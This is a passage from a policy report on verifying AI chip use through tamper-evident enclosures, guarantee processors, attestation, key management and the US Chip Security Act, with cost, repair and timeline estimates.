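| Chip package | Smallest; a breach exposes one accelerator | Hardest, because the wall is next to the die | Replace the accelerator | Longest; needs the chipmaker or packaging firm |
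| Accelerator board | Small; a breach exposes one accelerator | Air or liquid must cross the wall | Replace the board | Long; a new design for each model |
| Server or tray | Medium; a breach exposes four or eight | Air or liquid must cross the wall | Open the shell or lose part of the server | Shorter; trays have standard sizes |
| Rack | Large; a breach exposes 72 | Liquid pipes cross at a few points | Frequent openings, or spare accelerators | Shorter; racks have standard sizes |
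| Data center | Largest; thousands of accelerators and many staff inside | Unchanged | Normal | Shortest; most sites already have cameras |

Cooling is the main obstacle to a small enclosure. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 W. If the wall lies between the die and its cooler, the temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the power, *d* the thickness of the wall, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Take an area of 1,600 mm², roughly that of two large dies, and a wall 0.1 mm thick. With ordinary plastic film, at about 0.3 W per meter per degree, the difference would be 250°C, far more than a chip can survive. With a material that conducts at 5 W per meter per degree, it would be 15°C. The sensing mesh therefore has to sit in something much more conductive than the usual flexible plastic.

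Putting the cooler inside the wall avoids this, but the heat still has to get out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne propose vents filled with metal-coated foam. The foam blocks any straight path for a probe, and a radio sensor can monitor its shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the shell that passes its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger in the wall.

At the other extreme, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for a strong boundary around a building, with entry vestibules that stop one person from following another through a door, radio shielding, protected cable routes and shielded racks. These measures protect model weights from thieves. If the adversary owns the building, the guards work for the adversary, and the verifier needs its own cameras and staff. The standard also requires accelerators to protect a model when the host is compromised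 or somebody attacks the hardware.

### Repairs

Accelerators still fail when they are sealed in an enclosure. If each has a probability *p* of failing in a year and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among *n* accelerators that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an assumed *p* of 5%, that is 34% for a box of eight accelerators and 97.5% for a rack of 72.

There seems to be no published repair rate for sealed accelerators. The nearest measurement, which Petrie and Aarne take from Meta's Llama 3 paper, is 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. Applying that share to all 466 gives at most 363 hardware interruptions, or about 0.15 per accelerator per year.

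| Accelerators in the enclosure | At least one failure a year, assuming 5% each | At least one hardware interruption a year, at 0.15 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 4 | 19% | 46% |
| 8 | 34% | 71% |
| 72 | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

Not every interruption requires repairing an accelerator, because restarting a machine fixes some faults and others are in cables or switches outside the accelerator. The 5% assumption would be right if about a third of Meta's hardware interruptions had required opening the enclosure. Memory modules, power supplies and network cards inside the enclosure also fail.

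Every repair is an opportunity to tamper. A fleet of 80,000 accelerators with a 5% annual failure rate has about 4,000 failures a year, or 77 a week. If a technician opens an enclosure for each failure, the number of openings is the same whether an enclosure holds eight accelerators or a rack of 72. But opening the rack exposes nine times as many accelerators, so repairs are easier to supervise with smaller enclosures.

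The alternative is to leave the enclosure shut and include spares. At a 5% annual failure rate, about 81% of the accelerators would still work after four years, so an owner who wanted 72 at the end would have to start with about 88. That is 22% more hardware, although the spares could do useful work in the meantime. The increase would exceed the 20% burden that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable only with high-level political support. They add that spares suit racks like NVIDIA's, where every accelerator connects to central switches. Spares suit Google's processors less well, because those connect in a grid and one dead device disrupts the routes around it.

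### The interlock

A regulator can't tell what the accelerators in a server are doing just because the server is sealed. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor, ideally small and with an open design, is meant to provide that information. They call this processor and a secure enclosure together a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In the strongest version, the processor is an interlock, meaning that all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. The accelerator can then be a black box whose internal security nobody has to trust.

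Counting the operations behind a model shows how this would work.

1. Each accelerator restarts to clear its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. The interlock adds to this count as the accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches a list of every session that could have contributed to the data, with its count.
4. The receiving interlock merges that list into its own and keeps the higher count for each session.

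The list prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The list would take only about 30 MB for a million accelerators.

The owner could still bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor's approval for outside data, or delay its use. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, a model that needed 10²⁷ would take ten runs. A three-month delay between runs would add at least 27 months, because ten runs have nine gaps between them, though Petrie and Aarne give a total of 30 months or more.

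If the operation count still relies on the accelerator's own performance counters, an untrustworthy accelerator could report a low number. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor recompute a random sample of the work. They want it to match one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, so it could check about one operation in 192. An owner who falsified 1,000 operations would then escape detection about 0.5% of the time. But the processor has to read the inputs and outputs from the accelerator's memory, and the accelerator might return false data. Petrie and Aarne leave this problem open.

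How much the interlock can observe directly depends on where it is.

| Location | What it can observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Potentially all data and much of the chip's internal state | Needs the chipmaker's cooperation |
| Chiplet beside the die | Data entering or leaving the die, depending on its position | Little space, and up to 3,000 GB/s of memory traffic |
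| Inside the high-bandwidth memory | Model weights and gradients, including snapshots | Memory makers are only starting to add processors |
| Separate relay or switch, such as a network card | Traffic to other servers | Does not see the traffic inside the server or rack |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Existing cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits and handle up to 100 GB per second, and an operator can replace the cards. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines.

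But data can also enter or leave an accelerator without passing through a network card. In an NVL72 rack, NVLink bypasses the network cards, and the host sends work to each GPU inside its tray. A card that served as an interlock would need an enclosure around the whole rack and similar protection on the rack's other connections, including the management network. With a smaller enclosure, NVLink traffic would cross its boundary. The GPU could encrypt that traffic itself, but then the scheme would have to trust the GPU again. Otherwise the interlock would have to handle NVLink's 900 GB per second, nine times the card's capacity. This seems to be the biggest practical problem with the network-card version.

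Parts off the main data path are easier to add, but it is also easier to give them false data. The module that holds a server's management controller plugs into its own slot, so an operator could replace it with one that also serves as the guarantee processor. The new module could read the board's power use and perhaps the accelerator's memory. But the accelerator doesn't depend on it, so an owner could feed the module false readings, as with a governance device in a spare PCIe slot.

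Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version with a tamper-evident enclosure and a network-card interlock would take 2 to 10 person-years for the enclosure and 12 to 44 to study existing cards and design the processor. Logging each workload in a form the processor can check would take about 24, and automating the checks 14 or more. The total is roughly 52 to 92 person-years, within a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They think deployment could take two to four years if the result fits existing servers easily. Otherwise it would have to wait for the accelerator designers.

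### Whether to trust the chipmaker

A guarantee processor makes sense only if someone doesn't trust the accelerator. For its export controls, the US government can mostly rely on NVIDIA's design, and a license check on the accelerator's die is harder to remove than one on an added chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the leading firms in the supply chain are mostly in countries allied with the United States.

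That concentration becomes a problem in an agreement between the United States and China. China would have to believe that an American company hadn't built a hidden off-switch or a way around the rules into its chips. The United States would need the same confidence about Huawei's accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists what the parties would have to check if they didn't trust the designer. They would need to know who generated the chip's keys and how to stop the designer from abusing its power to sign firmware. They would also have to confirm that each chip matches its published design and that the design has no backdoor.

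Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that commercial designs aren't good enough for this purpose. Vendors rush to release products, plan for weaker attackers, and build their security features into proprietary systems that others can't easily copy. An open project such as Caliptra helps, but a published design can still hide a subtle weakness. They cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards.

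They propose several ways to build trust in the guarantee processor and the enclosure:

- Experts from all sides could review an existing design and ask for a reason behind every choice.
- Rival states could design new parts together.
- Each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.
- Each bloc could build an enclosure, with one inside the other.
- Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which gives it every reason to make them strong.

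Requiring two processors to agree protects against cheating but makes sabotage easier, since either bloc could stop the other's accelerators by making its own processor give wrong answers. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie reject having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors because a deliberate flaw in the license check could restrict the other side's chips.

Enclosures are also harder to verify than processors. Engineers can check a small processor's logic against a specification, and sometimes prove that it is correct. No comparable method exists for checking that an enclosure will resist every drill, laser and chemical. A state that helped design the enclosure could leave a weakness that only its own laboratory knew how to exploit. Using an open processor therefore shifts much of the distrust from the chip to the enclosure.

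The parties would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. If 1,000 devices had been compromised, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. (Their footnote describes this formula as the chance of catching none.) With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling can therefore expose large-scale cheating, but one compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

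A scheme that adds a processor must still account for the accelerator's designer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an untrusted designer could understate a chip's performance, which would undermine any count of its operations. Verifiers could compare the chip with known ones, or remove its layers and scan the circuits.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes moving the trusted equipment out of the server. A gateway with network taps would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, and the recordings would be used later to check whether the owner ran undeclared work. The parties would have to trust the gateway and know that no other cable left the building.

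These positions depend more on the use than on the person. Petrie designed the off-switch and the firmware license, which rely on the die, and also worked on flexHEG, which can leave the accelerator untrusted, though he and Aarne also list the die as one place for the interlock. For export controls, waiting for an international design would waste years. In a treaty between rivals, one side might never accept a check that only the other could inspect, however well it worked.

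### Apple's sealed servers

Apple already inspects and seals whole servers for Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes how a server enters service.

1. During manufacturing, Apple inventories the server's components and photographs them in high resolution.
2. It seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
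3. When the server reaches the data center, several teams check it again against independent records, while an observer from outside the company watches the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside the server's security processor.
5. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers with valid certificates, and only if their software appears in a public log.

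Apple also removed remote command-line access, so its own administrators can't log in and read requests. It publishes the software for outsiders to examine and, according to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, has extended its rewards for reporting flaws to cover the service.

A governance scheme could copy much of this. Photographing a board before sealing it provides a check on parts that can't attest, and the outside observer could be an international inspector. An authorizer could withhold licenses from uncertified servers, just as a user's device withholds its data from them.

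The main difference is that Apple wants its inspection to succeed. It designed the main processor, chose the other parts and runs the service, and the attacker in its threat model is somebody else. Under chip governance, the attacker owns the server, so records like Apple's would be the owner's own statement that it had followed the rules. Inspectors would have to photograph the boards, apply the seals and hold the certificate keys themselves, for servers from many manufacturers, some of which would not want to reveal their designs.

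Apple's way of limiting the damage from a successful physical attack doesn't work for chip governance either. Apple assumes a skilled attacker could break into a few servers, so it hides which user sent each request and encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. The attacker then can't direct a chosen person's data to a compromised server. An owner who breaks the seal on its own accelerators wants computing power rather than anyone's data, and gains it from every server it opens. The nearest equivalent is Aarne and Petrie's proposal to assign finished devices to customers at random, so that an owner who had compromised a batch in the factory couldn't arrange to buy it.

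In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would run some requests on Google Cloud, using other companies' hardware and buildings. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that this version combines confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Intel's CPUs with Google's Titan security chip. Carroll, the editor of Converge Digest, writes that Apple keeps hardware inventories that it can verify cryptographically. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple still controls all the software and was phasing in the full protections over the summer.

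The Google version is closer to chip governance because Apple has to check machines in another company's building. It also relies on the Intel technology whose attestation keys researchers extracted with an interposer. Using several vendors' roots of trust may make one stolen key less useful. Google's contract and reputation give it reasons not to tamper with the servers, but a government that had decided to break an agreement would have neither reason.

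## Who pays, who gains and what vendors want

Apple inspects and seals its servers because its customers want privacy. Chip governance needs similar work from companies whose customers mostly gain nothing from it, and smugglers would pay extra to avoid it. A die-only design leaves nearly all of this work to the accelerator's designer, while an all-component design requires some from every firm with firmware on the board.

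### What the accelerator designer gets

For a die-only design, the accelerator designer adds a license gate, a minimum firmware version and some one-way memory to the die. Petrie estimates that the added silicon is cheap, so the risk of a fault is probably a bigger deterrent than the cost. A bug in a circuit designed to stop the chip could ruin a whole generation of products, whereas customers can turn off a faulty encryption feature and keep working.

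In return, the designer might be able to export more easily. The U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill on verifying where exported chips are, calls for the Commerce Department to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with approved security mechanisms. That could matter a lot in Southeast Asia. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the department said on November 17, 2026 that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

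Location checks probably wouldn't reopen the Chinese market, because the export controls forbid the sale itself. NVIDIA tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Server makers and their suppliers

Under a die-only design, server makers only have to pass messages between the accelerator and the network. Under an all-component design, they would have to buy parts that can identify themselves, give the regulator a list of the parts in each server, and keep the list current after repairs. They have some reason to want this, because a signed list would help them prove which customer had received a diverted server, though ordinary shipping records may do that well enough. In November 2026, the Taiwanese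 server maker Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

Suppliers of management firmware, such as AMI, would have to handle many builds, because server makers adapt the firmware to their own boards. If a supplier had 20 customers with five boards each and four releases a year, its code would be in 400 builds a year, each with its own reference value. The supplier and its customers would have to agree on who signs and publishes those values. Cloud operators want measured firmware anyway, so the supplier might win orders by offering it. A die-only design would require no work from these companies.

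A switch maker has more to gain from adding a device identity than a retimer maker does, because switches may handle customers' plaintext. Customers who care about confidentiality therefore want to know what a switch is running. Customers whose traffic is already encrypted have little reason to care which firmware a retimer loaded, so better link encryption weakens the commercial case for attesting the parts that the traffic passes through.

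Adding a verifiable identity to a chip takes up a larger share of the price of low-priced components. Suppose it costs $10 million to add an identity block to a chip, certify it and run a certificate service for the life of the product, and the supplier sells a million units. That is $10 per unit, which is 0.03% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator but 25% of the price of a retimer at an assumed $40.

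The buyer of a server could easily afford to have an identity in each part. At $10 for each of 40 parts, the total is $400 on a machine with $240,000 worth of GPUs, or less than 0.2% of the GPU cost. But the retimer maker has to spend the money first, and a competitor that leaves the identity out can undercut it. Suppliers are therefore likely to wait until a large buyer or a regulator requires all of them to include one. Cloud companies have enough buying power to do that.

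### Operators and governments

Large cloud operators already want reports from every part of their own machines, so all-component attestation costs them less than it costs smaller firms. The new burden would be sharing those reports with a regulator, who could then see how often their hardware fails and when they repair it. Under a die-only design, they would share only a few signed messages per chip.

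Governments would have to pay for landmark servers, a register of keys and staff to follow up on missed replies. All-component attestation adds the work of judging mismatches in parts from dozens of suppliers. The government that controls exports gets information about where chips are and, with a license, a way to put pressure on buyers. The importing country's government bears some of the risk and gains much less in return, so it may discourage companies from buying the chips.

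### Features that nobody orders

Most of the parts of chip governance that already exist are ones that customers pay for. In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, the person answering explained that NVIDIA had traded security for performance in that mode "to meet customer demand". Customers wanted eight GPUs working together more than they wanted encrypted links, and had to wait for Blackwell to get both.

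| Feature | Why customers pay for it | What governance also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key on the die | To confirm that a rented GPU is genuine | A register that links each key to an owner and a site |
| Encrypted links | To hide models and data from the machine's operator | A limit on which chips may join, which the owner can't change |
| Secure boot and rollback protection | To keep intruders from installing bad firmware | An outsider who can raise the minimum version against the owner's wishes |
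| Confidential mode | To isolate a workload | Protections that stay on when the owner turns the mode off |
| Location records | To manage a large inventory | A quick reply signed by the GPU, and a penalty for silence |
| License gate | No reason | The whole feature |
| Protection from an owner with a laboratory | Little reason, since the owner is the customer | The whole feature |

For the first five rows, a regulator would need changes to existing products. The features in the last two rows have almost no commercial market, so a government would have to require them or pay for them.

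Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licenses to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting.

### Who holds the keys

In a die-only design, the chipmaker issues the certificates that determine which chips count as genuine and signs the firmware those chips run. Even if a regulator holds the license keys, anyone with the firmware signing key could release firmware that omits the license check or shuts the chip down on command. A stolen key, a court order or a dishonest employee could therefore undermine the scheme on every chip of that design.

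The usual remedy is to split the power. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker obtains any one key, and the chip accepts firmware only with signatures from two of three holders. The chance that the attacker gets at least two keys in a year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The same arithmetic applies to holders who refuse to sign. If each has a 1% chance of refusing an update, two of the three will refuse together about 0.03% of the time. With only two holders and both signatures required, either one could block an update, and the chance of that rises to about 2%.

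These figures assume the holders are independent. Three offices of one company aren't independent, because one government can compel all of them. Split keys don't protect against a flaw the designer left in the silicon.

If the chipmaker keeps sole control, its internal checks matter more. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. A week earlier, the company had said the officer would report to a board committee. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, calling the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". He was talking about compliance in general, but the same doubt would apply to a company that held the only signing keys for a governance scheme.

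### Who writes the list of approved parts

All-component attestation spreads the keys among many suppliers, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the policy, which lists the parts and firmware versions that pass. A server that fails attestation may lose its license, so a supplier left off the list is effectively shut out of the market.

NVIDIA would be an obvious candidate to write the policy for its own servers, since it already publishes reference values and runs a verifier. But it also sells network cards and switches that compete with those of Broadcom and Intel, so it could approve its own parts on the day of release, take months to approve a competitor's, and plausibly cite security as the reason. There is no sign that NVIDIA plans this, but a regulator shouldn't have to trust it not to.

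If only the manufacturer can add a replacement part to the regulator's records, an independent repair shop can't return a server to service, and the manufacturer can charge what it likes for repairs. Used parts may become worthless even if they still work.

Under the version of the Chip Security Act offered in the House in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), one way to comply is for a company headquartered in the United States, or another entity the Commerce Department considers reliable, to attest regularly that all its chips are accounted for. A US company must certify that it has secure control over operation, repair and disposal, and it or its subsidiaries must carry out or directly supervise any repairs. This makes sense for preventing diversion, since a repairer can take a broken GPU off site, but it also favors large US cloud companies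 over foreign operators and outside repair firms.

A regulator could limit these effects by publishing the tests that a part must pass, setting a deadline for decisions, and letting an inspector, not the manufacturer, register replacements. It could also require attestation only from parts that can invalidate the claim being checked, so fewer suppliers could be excluded.

### NVIDIA on kill switches and tracking

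NVIDIA publicly opposed hardware controls in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that no secret back door is good.

A published license check that buyers can inspect avoids the objection to secrecy but not the one about hackers, because anyone who steals or controls the authorizer's keys can decide which chips run. For a buyer, a license that chips must renew is also effectively a kill switch, since the chip stops if the authorizer does nothing.

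NVIDIA also had customers to reassure. Days before the statement, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful GPU that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Even a proposal for a location check can therefore cost a chipmaker sales.

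NVIDIA's position on tracking has since changed considerably. When it introduced its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, it didn't say whether the software would help against smuggling, according to Infobae. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

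In private, NVIDIA seems to have been more confident. Foster, who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment, so this is one supporter's account of a conversation.

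On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export compliance programs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that NVIDIA will require Fleet Intelligence, its previously voluntary fleet-monitoring software, for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers will use the software's records in Commerce Department audits, and NVIDIA will keep checking sites after delivery. The company says the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

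This gives honest operators a reason to install the software. But TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that Fleet Intelligence doesn't give data directly to NVIDIA and can't find smuggled chips by itself. The data in question seems to be location and inventory records, since NVIDIA's servers do check the firmware evidence. The requirement will work only if somebody compares those records with sales and investigates the chips that never appear in them.

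NVIDIA supports only location and sales limits. It wants Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. It has not publicly withdrawn its opposition to kill switches.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Act's hardware requirements have become weaker since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025. The table compares that bill with the amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defense bill in June 2026.

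| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A way to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted them |
| Where the check can be | In software, firmware, hardware or a physical mechanism | Same, with site audits, company attestations and pings listed as examples |
| First deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
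| Later study | Includes workload verification and ways to modify illegally acquired chips | Covers tamper prevention and other methods, but no longer names those two |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Products left out | No list | CPUs, network switch chips and products inside the United States, among others |

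Neither text requires the check to happen on the accelerator die. Under the June version, an auditor's visit could be enough. The ping option calls for a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware, so a program on the host might qualify even though the owner controls the host. To rule that out, the Commerce Department would have to require the GPU's signature inside the timed reply in its regulations.

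The June text also doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which limits where a chip works), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It doesn't forbid the department from requiring them, and the department keeps its other powers over exports. But the Act alone would not force chipmakers to build a license gate or give retimer or switch makers a reason to add identities. It covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and explicitly excludes CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic.

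The Commerce Department could also waive the requirements if it found that they burdened US competitiveness too heavily, that they conflicted with national security, and that other export powers couldn't deal with a large supply of foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to Mandate's bill tracker entry *HR-3447-119*. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers but not endorsed it.

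Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching it to the final defense bill on December 3. Eastland's sources said he was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed and that negotiators had made only minimal changes. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so the June wording may not match the law. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

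### The arguments over the Act

Supporters argue that existing controls fail once a chip has left the country. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, cited Justice Department charges from March 2026 that three people conspired to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reports. The Senate bill also presents verification as good for exporters, because a government that can check where chips are may allow larger and faster shipments.

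GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which sell location technology, wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. They acknowledged that they would benefit. This account comes from Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, which summarized an NBC report.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale, that it creates a new target for hackers, and that the cost falls on honest companies while smugglers find ways around it. On feasibility, he adds that pings are easy to route through proxies. The proxy objection works against a check that only looks at network addresses, but it fails against a timed check in which the GPU signs each reply, because relaying a ping only adds delay.

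Hoefer is right that a GPU's location is weak evidence of how it is used. A GPU in Singapore may serve a US company or an intermediary for a Chinese one, and its reply looks the same either way. The Act can't solve that problem. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a separate rule that month on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad.

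The security objection is stronger against some mechanisms than others. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* points out that manufacturers sell the same chips to the US government, the military and critical infrastructure. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate those chips or disable them. An audit adds no code to a chip, and a signed reply adds very little. A way to modify chips remotely would be far more dangerous, and this was the part of the 2025 bill that the Center criticized. The June text no longer mentions it.

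Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the Act asks too little. She objects that the committee's version requires only "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips in or out. She wants random or short-notice visits and much shorter deadlines. Rehman notes that she has no legal background, but her reading of the deadlines fits the June text.

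Cost is the least documented part of the debate. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that pings were the cheapest of the Act's options and the hardest to evade. If so, choosing audits instead would not save money, except perhaps for an operator that already counts its chips.

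### How long each route takes

Chip governance could start with firmware and inspections long before new silicon is common. The times below come from Petrie, from Petrie and Aarne, and from the June text of the Act.

| Route | Who has to act | Time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits or location software | Exporters, operators, Commerce Department | One year after enactment | The owner controls the host |
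| License check in GPU firmware | Accelerator designer | One year at best | Owners can refuse the update |
| New network card and tamper-evident enclosure | Card designer, server makers | Two to four years, if it fits existing servers | Some traffic bypasses the card |
| Attestation from every part | Every supplier on the board | No published estimate | The slowest supplier sets the date |
| New circuits on the die | Accelerator designers | One to four years, then 2.7 to 3.9 more | Older chips stay useful in the meantime |

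Firmware updates can reach chips already in use, but the older the chip, the less reason its owner has to install them. If owners refuse, a chipmaker can stop supporting them or selling them new chips, which works on a cloud company planning its next purchase but not on someone who bought smuggled chips.

Board changes come in between. A server maker can put a management controller with a better root of trust into its next model without waiting for a new GPU, and an operator can replace a network card in an existing server. But nobody can later add an identity to a retimer that was soldered onto a board in 2025.

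The all-component design also depends on every supplier being ready. If ten suppliers each had an 80% chance of delivering attestable parts within two years, and their delays were independent, the chance of all ten being ready would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A regulator could at first accept servers with a few parts that cannot attest, but it would then need to set an end date for that exception.

Suppose the leading chip designers started work on new on-die circuits in December 2026. If the change took one year and older chips stayed useful for another 2.7 years, chips without the circuits would drop out of frontier use around August 2030. If the change took four years and older chips stayed useful for another 3.9 years, that would happen in late 2034.

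The older chips would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year, even before they went out of use. Assuming that installed computing power doubled every year and that all new chips had the circuits from a certain date, chips without them would make up 15% of the total after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9. But a large enough group of older chips could still train a model that a regulator wanted to prevent. A treaty that set an absolute limit on computing power would have to count them or buy them back.

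The Act's schedule is also slow. If the President signed it in mid-December 2026, the Commerce Department's first report to Congress would be due in July 2027 and its proposed regulations by September. Exported chips would need some mechanism by December 2027. The department's study of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later, and it could then take until December 2030 to require any of them. Chips exported just before that date could stay useful for frontier work until 2033 or 2034, so a designer that waited for the law would save almost no time compared with the slowest estimate for new silicon.
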